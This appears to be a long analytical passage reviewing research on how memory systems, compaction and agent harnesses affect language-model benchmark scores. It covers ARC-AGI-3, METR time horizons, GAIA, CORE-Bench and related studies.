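Critics of Astra's 99.9% say the score was achieved by an assembled system rather than by the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that the adapter is proprietary and rival developers cannot use it. TNW notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call with OpenAI's models. Another company would have to provide its own version for its models, which ARC Prize's definition of the adapter allows.

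OpenAI replies that it trains its models to reason in private and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so the standard harness, which discards it, puts them in a situation they were not trained for. The two settings contain no knowledge of the games and give the model no code tools. They let it use its own earlier reasoning and a compressed record of its play.

The comparison with people supports this side, in my view more than ARC Prize's original rules allowed. Human testers had no notepad or code, but they remembered why they had made their last move. They kept their unspoken thoughts from turn to turn as well as what they had said aloud.

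There is still a case for the standard harness. It tells the model that its reply will carry forward, so the model can preserve what it needs, and deciding what to preserve is part of the skill that long projects require. With the adapter, the provider's software does some of that work. Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning that the adapter carries forward, so they can't check what caused the difference in results. And because each provider's features differ, comparing two models with their adapters partly compares the two companies' memory software.

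The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers software made for the benchmark off limits but accepts general settings available to every API user. His standard excludes a prompt full of advice about the games but allows retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

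For a safety test, the second question is usually the urgent one, because users run models with those features. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the standard harness would have recorded 17.5%, although the same weights could score 98.0%. A similar mistake had happened before, according to OpenAI, which was surprised by a low public score and then found that the tester's harness dropped the model's reasoning.

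A higher test score doesn't necessarily mean that people can do more with a model. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings when OpenAI ran its experiment in July, so their users gained nothing when Sol's score tripled. A developer whose own agent was still discarding its reasoning could have seen a real improvement that day by changing how the agent called the model.

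## Which parts of a memory system do the work

The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons kept the model fixed, but each switched on retained reasoning and compaction together. Other experiments change one part of the memory system at a time, such as the record itself, the tools for searching it, the size of the context window or the instructions for summarising.

### A log that keeps everything

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, tested about the simplest memory a harness can have. After every action, the harness adds an entry to a text file with the action's number, the level, the score, the agent's short statement of its plan, the action and the resulting board. It never summarises or deletes anything. The agent searches the file with the ordinary tools of a coding agent. It can open the file, look for a pattern with the command grep, or write a Python program that goes through the whole record.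 (This is the harness from which Strands Agents took its searchable log.)

The baseline was the same coding agent without the log. It saw the current board, had a context window of about 250,000 tokens, could run code and could save anything in files. Both agents played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with a limit of 500 actions per game. The log added 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%, averaged over five runs. The instructions were about 30 lines long. A rival harness for GPT-5.5, with about 600 lines of instructions and two subagents, scored 45.1% but used 5.8 times as many tokens.

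The log made little difference in two short games where the board shows most of what a player has to know, and both agents did well in them. It mattered much more in a game where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on that game in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. With the log, it wrote a program that simulated the game and used it to plan routes of more than 50 moves. In a different game, Claude Fable 5 ran every logged action through a similar program, compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong. An agent that had kept only a summary would have had no recorded boards to compare.

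Fox and colleagues also tried a log that kept only the latest 25 actions, and the complete log did better. Part of the gain might still come from having the boards in a file, where a program can read them without mistakes, but if that were the whole benefit, 25 boards should have been enough.

### The tools for searching it

The log was of little use until the agent could search it well. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the complete log and added tools in steps:

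| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Opening files | 23.1% |
| + searching for patterns | 27.2% |
| + Python | 38.3% |
| + writing and editing files | 41.2% |

The agent in the first row has a perfect log but can only read it, and it scored slightly below the agent with every tool and no log, which scored 24.0%. Python made the largest difference, 11.1 points. Some of that gain comes from computation rather than memory, but the agent without the log also had Python and still scored only 24.0%.

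The last step, writing files, added only 2.9 points, although files are where an agent keeps its notes. To test the notes more directly, Fox and colleagues emptied the agent's folder after every call:

| Agent's folder | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 41.2% | 24.0% |
| Emptied after every call | 40.7% | 19.9% |

Notes raised the agent's score by about 4 points when it had no other memory. When it also had the log, notes lowered the score by half a point, which is well within the variation between runs. Finding and writing files made up 59% of the agent's tool calls without the log and 19% with it.

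The log contains the agent's plans and earlier analyses as well as events, so emptying the folder removed its notes but left some of its earlier thinking. The result therefore doesn't show that a bare record of events is enough. OpenAI had credited text like those plans and analyses with much of the gain from its two settings. Testing the agent with a log of only boards and actions would show how much that text contributes.

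### Five lives in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single life can last more than 10,000 actions. Fox and colleagues let an agent play five lives in a row and kept the log from one life to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win.

In the first life, with no earlier lives to consult, the log helped only modestly. After five lives, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, over ten series for each. The open-weight model Kimi K3 reached 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. An agent's best score tends to rise over five lives by luck even if it learns nothing, so the gap between agents with and without the log is better evidence of the log's effect than the rise in scores.

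Every life in a series started from the same random seed, the number the game uses to generate its dungeon. A record of where the stairs were may therefore help directly in the next life, but few real projects repeat the previous one so closely.

### Why a log can beat a summary

Whoever writes a summary has to decide what to keep before knowing what the agent will need. A log lets the agent pick out what is relevant later, when it has a specific question. For example, the theatre's rule about whole cents didn't matter again until the agent began the refund page.

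Summaries also become less detailed as the history gets longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that when the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, the summary grew only about threefold, leaving about a sixteenth as much space for each part of the history. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one hardly changed its length.

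Some harnesses fold new events into the previous summary each time they update it, which creates a further risk of losing old facts. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes this design in OpenClaw, the general-purpose harness that ARC Prize also tried. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a fact from the first window, the chance that the fact survives 15 rewrites is 0.95^15, or 46%. A log always keeps the fact, but the agent has to find it. If the agent finds it 80% of the time, however old it is, the summary is more likely to supply the fact for the first four rewrites, and the log is more likely to from the fifth on.

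A summary can also contain things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, point out that compaction prompts ask for decisions and next steps, so the summary mixes what the environment showed with what its writer inferred, and the agent can't tell them apart afterwards. With one widely used summariser, they traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary, and most of those entries weren't supported by anything the environment had returned. The 83% is hard to interpret on its own, because agents also act on summary entries in successful runs. Their remedy resembles the check on handovers in the earlier calculation. A separate model looks for a source for each entry, and the harness removes any entry without one.

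This doesn't make summaries unnecessary. The agents Fox and colleagues tested ran mainly in Codex and Claude Code, which compact the context when the window fills, with or without a log. The experiment therefore compares compaction plus a log with compaction plus only the agent's own notes.

### Does the size of the window matter?

If an agent can look up what has left its context window, a small window should hurt its performance less. Fox and colleagues lowered the point at which Codex compacts from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. With the log, GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.2% to 44.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Without the log, its score fell with each reduction. Kimi K3 showed the same pattern in a much simpler harness. When its limit went from 1 million tokens to 100,000, its score stayed within 0.3 points with the log and dropped by more than five points without it. Each reduced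 setting had only one run.

The comparison of window sizes in *EdgeBench* seems to contradict this. On 42 tasks in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about five points higher with the larger window than with the smaller one throughout the twelve hours.

The two results are consistent if a searchable log can substitute for a large window. The agents in EdgeBench relied on compaction and on files they wrote themselves. So did the agent without the log, which also did worse with a small window. Kimi's loss of just over five points is about the size of the gap in EdgeBench.

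The kind of task may also matter. A player who wants to know what a purple block did last time knows what to search for. In EdgeBench's scientific analysis and large software projects, the useful connection may be between two results that nobody would think to look up together, and a model is more likely to notice it if both are in its context window. Running EdgeBench with a complete log at both window sizes would help to separate these explanations.

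The gap narrowed slightly over the twelve hours. We would expect it to widen if an agent with a small window lost a little more at each handover, so this is mild evidence against steadily accumulating damage. It is only mild because EdgeBench counts the best result so far, which a later lapse can't lower.

Another EdgeBench experiment measured the combined effect of all the agent's memory. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for twelve hours, keeping its files, feedback and history, or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh attempts scored 36.1, a difference of 6.9 points.

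### Deleting by dependency

Inspect's clearing removes text according to its kind and age, whereas *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) introduces a method, Context Window Lifecycle, that removes text according to what still depends on it. The agent divides its work into episodes as it works. In an exploratory episode, it gathers information and then writes a short description of what it learned. At the start of an action episode, in which it changes something, it must name the explorations it relies on.

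When the context window exceeds its budget, here 80,000 tokens, a program removes content without calling a model. It starts by removing the oldest finished action, because an action's effects remain in the files. It may remove an exploration only after it has removed every action that relied on it. Within an exploration, it removes the reasoning first, then long search results, then file contents and command output, and finally the rest. It never removes the user's messages.

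In the theatre project, reading the payment manual would be an exploration, and building the payment page would be an action that relies on it. The program deletes the record of the edits before it deletes the manual. If the agent names the manual when it starts the refund page, the program keeps the manual until that work is finished. Otherwise, the program may delete it halfway through. The agent still has to judge what matters, but it does so when it starts a piece of work rather than when the context window is full.

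GPT-5.4 used this method to work through the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one uninterrupted session. It solved 68.25% of them, averaged over five runs, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. The long session used 80 million tokens and cost $55, or about 70 cents per million tokens. At that price, the total probably counts text again each time the model reread it, which would make it equivalent to about 1,000 calls with a full context window.

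A sequence of separate tasks is a much easier test of memory than one long task. Nothing in task 12 helps with task 13, so an agent could forget everything between tasks without lowering its score. The agent with fresh sessions did this and scored 68.40%. The experiment shows that context left over from earlier tasks need not hurt performance, which is useful given context rot, but it can't show whether the method keeps the information that later work requires.

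When tasks are separate, an error in one also doesn't affect the others. An agent that gets each task right 99% of the time would get about 99% of 89 separate tasks right. If those tasks were stages of a single project, each building on the one before, it would complete the project only 41% of the time (0.99^89).

Semenov and Dorofeev tried a few linked tasks, running each method once. In the Linux kernel, the agent had to add a function that reports on running programs, then make its results available as a file, then build the kernel and test it. With ordinary compaction, the summary after the first task described what the function did but left out details needed to connect the file to it, so the agent had to search the code again. Their own method kept those details. Both runs completed the first three tasks and had trouble with the fourth, where the agent using their method got stuck in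 a loop until a person helped.

When the token budget was too tight, at about 50,000, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept re-exploring the same code. If forgotten information is still in the environment, an agent can find it again, so it can still succeed but takes longer.

### Learning from bad summaries

If a harness has to summarise an agent's history, it can at least do so with better instructions. In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on practice tasks with its full history and again with a compressed one. For the tasks it solved only with the full history, they had a model compare the two histories, explain what the compression had lost, and rewrite the compression instructions. In a second round, the model examined successful runs to see which information the agent had used, so that the instructions could be changed to keep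 less.

The table gives results for GPT-4.1, an older model, on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The last column shows the average peak context size.

| What the agent sees of its history | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.0% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 9,930 |
| The latest steps | 45.8% | 84.2% | 39.6% | 15.9% | 6,730 |
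| Past steps most similar to the current query | 27.4% | 61.4% | 12.5% | 7.9% | 8,390 |
| A summary with general instructions | 43.5% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 6,930 |
| A summary with ACON's instructions | 56.5% | 86.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 7,330 |

Rewriting the instructions raised the score by 13 points with no change to the model. The average then matched that of the full history, and the peak fell by 26%. The new instructions also roughly matched the full history on two other benchmarks, and on one of them the peak fell by more than half.

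The average doesn't show that the agent did worse with ACON's summary on the hard tasks, which are also the longest. It solved 19 of 63, compared with 25 when it had its full history. The abstract of *ACON* (ICML 2026) claims better results than other compression methods, and the table supports that, but not the idea that a good summary does no harm on long tasks. Even on the hard tasks, the histories peaked at around 12,000 tokens, so the agent could always have kept everything, which it couldn't do on a job of 3 million tokens.

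Compressing the history rarely saved money either. The summaries need extra calls, and they change the start of the context, so the provider can't reuse its earlier processing at a discount. Fox and colleagues saw the same effect. With the smaller window, GPT-5.5 read about half as many tokens per game, but the cost stayed about the same.

### Getting a note to the agent in time

A well-kept note doesn't help if the agent doesn't think to look for it. Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, studied this problem with GPT-5.4-mini on 173 tasks in simulated personal apps that require facts from earlier work. One of their methods attaches a condition to a note. For example, a note to run the tests before releasing a program gets a small function that recognises a release command, and the harness shows the agent the note when it is about to give one. This method would suit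 the theatre's ban on test emails well, since the harness could show the ban before every email.

With this method the agent passed 41.2% of checkpoints, compared with 36.5% for the best of six existing memory systems. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the systems also differ in what they store. In a cleaner test, Zhuang and colleagues took Mem0, an existing system that extracts facts and finds them by similarity, and only added searches at the moments when the agent was about to need personal information. Its score rose from 29.5% to 35.3% because the added searches found facts that were already in storage. They also raised the time per task from 181 to 330 seconds, while the method with conditions took 83 seconds.

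Timing mattered most late in a task. Between the early and late checkpoints, the pass rate fell 12.2 points with plain Mem0 and 0.7 points with the conditions.

### Raw records or distilled lessons?

Findings conflict most sharply over what a memory should contain. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built an agent from interchangeable parts that exchange information in a fixed format, so that they could replace only the memory. In one benchmark, the agent is a courier in a simulated city, scored on profit per hour. With GPT-5 mini and a memory that mostly returned raw observations, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting earned 8.54. With a memory that combined raw history, summaries of experience and general lessons, it earned 30.67. With the same change, an agent that plans before acting went from 6.18 to 26.78.

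They conclude that memory helps only when it is structured, and that distilled strategies help planning more than exact records do. The log that Fox and colleagues tested is an exact record, and it helped a great deal.

How the record reaches the model probably explains much of this. The courier's memory retrieves pieces of history and gives them to the model as text. GPT-5.5 was in a similar position when it could only open the log, and the log didn't help it much either. The log helped more once the agent could run code over it and extract what it wanted, such as every move that raised the score. If this is right, the record has to be organized, but the agent reading it can do that as well as the system writing it. GPT-5 mini is also a weaker model and may need more of the organizing done in advance. Nobody has yet given the courier a complete log and Python, or given GPT-5.5 the courier's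 best memory in the games.

The experiments agree more about how an agent accesses its memory than about what the memory should contain. Storing the right information achieved little when the agent could only read through it, when the harness selected old steps by similarity, or when the agent didn't query it. Memory also made little difference when the current state already showed what the agent needed, as in the short games.

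The log is a good example for the overhang argument. A developer could add its one text file and page of instructions to an existing agent in an afternoon, and it raised GPT-5.5's score by 17 points without any training. But this depended on the model writing good search programs without detailed guidance. The same file would probably have helped a 2023 model much less, so the overhang here arose from the model's skill at programming.

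## Comparisons across models and harnesses

The tests of logs, summaries and notes each changed one part of a memory system. Other researchers have compared whole harnesses, including their tools, instructions and loops, across several models. Their results seem to conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a bare loop on METR's tasks, but its score on another benchmark nearly doubled when testers moved it to Claude Code.

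### METR tries Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that this made models look weaker than they are, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own harnesses. METR published a comparison in February 2026.

ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe adds deliberation before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare them, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions, which include keeping a to-do list on long tasks.

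METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so Claude Code and Codex were each compared with whichever of METR's two harnesses seemed stronger for that model.

METR used bootstrapping to check whether a difference could be due to chance. In outline, a program repeatedly draws tasks at random from the test with replacement, so each sample includes some tasks several times and others not at all. It then compares the two time horizons on each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but researchers usually want one side to win at least 95% of samples before they call a difference significant.

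These percentages don't measure the size of a difference. A harness that is slightly better at every task could win nearly every sample, while one that is much better at a few tasks might win far fewer. METR's result rules out a large, consistent advantage for the products, but not a modest one.

The products might have needed more tokens than their budgets allowed. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising as it neared its budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

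An agent may use 8 million tokens without going past one context window. If the budget counts text each time the model rereads it, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens a turn uses 8 million in about 90 turns, roughly when a 200,000-token window fills up. On the same assumptions, 32 million tokens cover about four windows and three handovers. METR does not report how many runs went that far.

The transcripts show that planning tools, which are meant to keep an agent on course, can also keep it on course towards a poor solution. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR guesses that the model tends to tick items off a list and avoid unticking them. On another task, which allowed a limited number of queries, the agent used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

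METR also notes that its versions of the two products had rough edges, and that extra instructions not to give up early might have improved them moderately. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5-Codex might be better suited to Codex than plain GPT-5, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. People mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply.

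### A scratchpad that helped no model

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested a memory feature on ten open-weight models. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing that take a person from five minutes to over two hours, and ran each task three times with each combination of model and harness. One harness was ReAct with the conversation history in view. The other added a scratchpad where the model could save notes, which the harness included in every later call.

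The score was the share of a task's subtasks that the agent completed, weighted by importance. On tasks that take people over half an hour, no model scored higher with the scratchpad. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed by it and four as unaffected. The clearest drops were for Kimi K2.5, from 0.85 to 0.71, and for Mistral 24B, from 0.71 to 0.58. Two of the six lost only 0.03, as did DeepSeek V3, which Khanal and colleagues count as unaffected, so the harm is clear for only four models.

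The paper suggests that the scratchpad did more harm than good. Writing a note uses up a step, and the growing notes take up space in every call. The harness stopped a run at 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both figures) or after 120,000 tokens of input. Within those limits the agent could still see its history, so its notes were mostly redundant.

Many of these tasks were also long only by human standards. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight tool calls. Khanal and colleagues advise against adding this kind of memory to long tasks without careful adjustment. Their results support this advice for tasks that fit in one context window, but may not apply to an agent on its tenth window, which no longer has its full history in context.

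### Swapping the harness or running it again

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks. With MiniMax M2.5, they solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap between harnesses running the same model was 8 points, or four tasks.

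How the agents failed depended more on the harness. In Goose, both models tended to stop when they got stuck. In OpenHands they more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they ran out of time. Two harnesses with the same score can therefore need different kinds of supervision.

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between OpenCode, which used 1.1 to 1.5 million, and Goose, which used 28,000 to 37,000. But Goose's figure with Qwen comes to about 750 tokens a turn, which is hardly enough for the instructions, let alone the history that a harness normally sends with every call. Goose's count may be incomplete, and Vats and Golev name differences in accounting as a possible cause of the gap. The difference between OpenCode and OpenHands was 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

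With 50 tasks and one run each, a harness effect is hard to tell from luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, dealt with this by also rerunning harnesses with nothing changed. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness.

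No harness led consistently. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Four of the models also attempted the benchmark's other 447 tasks, where their scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

A few pairings did show real differences. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Some of its replies hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode did not let the model continue them. Over two runs on the hard tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Two developers who each tested a different one of these models would have drawn opposite conclusions about OpenCode.

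Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much. Results were similar on *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, where running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three harnesses produced modest differences in quality and large ones in running time.

### Five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences. He ran five models in three harnesses on the two easier levels of GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks also used to test COMPASS. He published his predictions in advance, so he couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

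One harness was ReAct. Another, which he modelled loosely on Triframe, had a planner, an actor and a rater that shared one record of the task. In the third, a planner wrote a plan without using tools, and an executor carried it out in a fresh context. The table shows the share of correct answers at Level 2, the harder of the two levels, excluding runs that ended in a particular error from Anthropic's service.

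| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace made four predictions:

- At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between harnesses at Level 1. Haiku showed one of 23 points.
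- More capable models would depend less on the harness. They did not. The largest gap in the whole experiment, 28 points, belonged to Opus at Level 2.
- The three-role harness would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. This mostly held for the Claude models. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, the advantage at Level 2 was too small to distinguish from chance.
- Planning in advance would help most on questions that come with a document. The data didn't support this, though only 16 questions had one.

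The 28-point gap is uncertain because the error from Anthropic's service ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the three-role harness and none with ReAct. The gap would be 14 points if Opus had got all 43 wrong and 31 points if it had got them all right. Some of these errors occurred because the agent tried to use web addresses that compaction had removed from the conversation.

ReAct also used a web browser where the other two harnesses used a search tool, and unlike them it had no text editor. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the loop's structure from that of the tools' quality. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and Opus's scores differ by less than 2 points between them. Starace also turned private reasoning off for every model to save money. A separate planner may help more when the model has no other chance to think before it acts.

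### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for harnesses. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton, which tests 18 models on benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and science. On most benchmarks, each model runs in both a general harness and one built for that benchmark.

They asked whether the harness or the model explains more of the variation in scores, once cost and benchmark are taken into account. Their regression has roughly this form:

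ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b × ln(cost) + benchmark effect + (harness effect or model effect),

where p is the share of tasks solved. The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Cost and benchmark alone gave an adjusted R² of 0.519, which means that they accounted for about half of the variation, after a correction for the number of variables. Gundlach and colleagues then added either an effect for each model or an effect for each harness. The harness effects improved the fit more.

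Most specialist harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so a harness may score high because its benchmark is easy. The benchmark effect corrects for this by comparing harnesses only with others on the same tasks. But the comparison still seems to favour harnesses. The effect for a specialist harness has to fit only one benchmark, while the effect for a model is a single number that has to fit all of them, even though the model may be good at coding and poor at browsing. Controlling for cost can also reduce the effect attributed to models, since more capable models tend to be more expensive.

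The result also depends on the general harness, because nearly every comparison uses it as the baseline. In that harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the specialist harnesses would have looked amazing against a baseline without tools.

On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the general harness does seem to be the weak point. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports leaderboard scores of 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a specialist harness and 34% in the general one, and of 46% and 12% for GPT-5. On tasks from the same benchmark, scores in Liu and Han's three harnesses seldom differed by more than a few points. Liu and Han tested different models, but the 34-point gaps probably reflect one unsuitable harness more than the usual difference between good ones.

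For the same accuracy, costs differed between harnesses by up to about 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in the best cases changing the harness cut costs as much as about two years of progress would. They also found that a new harness could help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from the general harness to the specialist one.

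### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

The clearest case on the leaderboard is CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Princeton team had built a harness for it, CORE-Agent, that works with any model. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in it. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the compiler project, then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked, and in December 2025 it published the figures in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

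| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Carlini had also noticed mistakes in the grading. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset had gone offline. These corrections raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Only the 36-point difference between 42% and 78% is due to the harness, because the corrections changed the test and not the agent.

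The newer Opus scored 9 points lower than the older one in CORE-Agent, but about 36 points higher in Claude Code. Anyone who had relied on CORE-Agent, the standard harness, would have concluded that Anthropic's new model was worse at this kind of work.

The Princeton team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. That fits the two Opus models, but Sonnet 4.5 gained only slightly more from Claude Code than Sonnet 4 did (18 points versus 14). Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. That also fits the Opus models better than the Sonnets, since Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent as well.

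### Whether the baseline keeps its history

METR and the Princeton team tested the same model in the same product and got very different results, but they compared it with different harnesses and used different tasks.

A memory feature can add little if the simpler harness already keeps the whole history in context. This is consistent with the results for the scratchpad that Khanal and colleagues tested and for mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its history and did about as well as Claude Code. ReAct also builds on the results of its earlier actions. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning, and scores rose sharply when OpenAI's settings preserved it.

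But large gains from a new harness don't always come from better memory. The Princeton team doesn't mention lost history in its account of CORE-Bench, and both of its explanations concern how well the model and the instructions suit each other. On GAIA, the harnesses differed in their tools as well as their loops.

### Whether the work overflows the window

Most of these comparisons used tasks that fit in one context window, where compaction and notes make little difference. Vats and Golev stopped each run after 15 minutes. A mini-SWE-agent run ends when its history outgrows the window. This cannot have happened often, because the harness did not do much worse than Claude Code, even on tasks that take people one to four hours or more.

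*MedicalHarness* (2026) provides a more direct test, because one of its four groups of tasks tests memory. Across five models on all the tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results and the harness for 12%. The rest came from specific model-harness pairings (12%) and chance (18%). The harness mattered most on the memory tasks, where its effect was 0.64 times as large as the model's, compared with 0.18 on the tool-use tasks. Among the three main models, it was 1.45 times as large. This ratio may partly reflect the choice of models, because three models of similar ability leave less variation for the model to explain.

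A short test could miss large differences between harnesses. Two harnesses that get 90% and 99% of handovers right would do equally well on a task without handovers, but very differently on the 15-handover job described earlier. Results like those of Liu and Han are good evidence that popular harnesses are about equally useful for fixing a bug, but we can't use them to determine which one could keep a project going for a week.

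### Whether the model can use the harness

The same harness can also help one model and hurt another. Haiku did far worse when it had to follow a finished plan than when a rater checked its work, while Gemini did better with the plan. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench and lowered Opus 4.1's. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Models start nearly all their own repairs, but they need the harness to report failures in a form they can use. On all three benchmarks, Kimi did best with openJiuwen, a harness that catches the kind of error Kimi often makes.

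Stronger models do not always seem to need less help, or to make better use of it. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses. On a lenient measure of success, the weaker models' scores varied more between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation. When only a full score counted, the correlation nearly vanished (+0.16). Kimi K2.5, which lost the most from the scratchpad, was one of the three best models in that test.

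Explaining these results by a model's ability to use a harness risks circular reasoning if the only evidence of that ability is whether the model gained from the harness. A fair test would measure use separately, for example by counting how often the agent opens its notes when they contain something it needs. The comparisons in this section mostly report only scores and costs.

The Princeton team expects companies to fit their models more and more closely to their own harnesses, which outside developers can't do without access to the weights. If Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5, the 36-point gain that followed the change of harness depended on the model's earlier training.

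## When models are trained to manage their own memory

If a developer trains a model to use particular memory software, it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from the software or the training. The Princeton team could only guess that Anthropic had tuned Opus 4.5 for Claude Code. OpenAI has been more explicit about one of its models.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for Codex. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in one task and had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

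METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for this release, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and called the 18% increase on trend. If bad handovers were the main limit on agents, the increase should have been larger. The confidence interval for the new estimate is wide, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models alike, so the comparison is more reliable than either estimate.

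METR's main result came from its own default harness, so it doesn't test compaction in Codex. METR also tried the model in Codex and in a simple harness with automatic compaction, and it seemed to do worse in both. In Codex, its estimated time horizon was under an hour. These findings are preliminary, because METR could not use exactly the same tasks and had spent much less time refining the compaction harness.

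Better handovers should help most on very long work. METR had two projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt got notably further. Three of the five attempts used an early version of the model. Training for compaction therefore brought no visible jump between these two models on the tasks METR could measure. It could still bring a larger gain on projects lasting weeks, which METR did not test.

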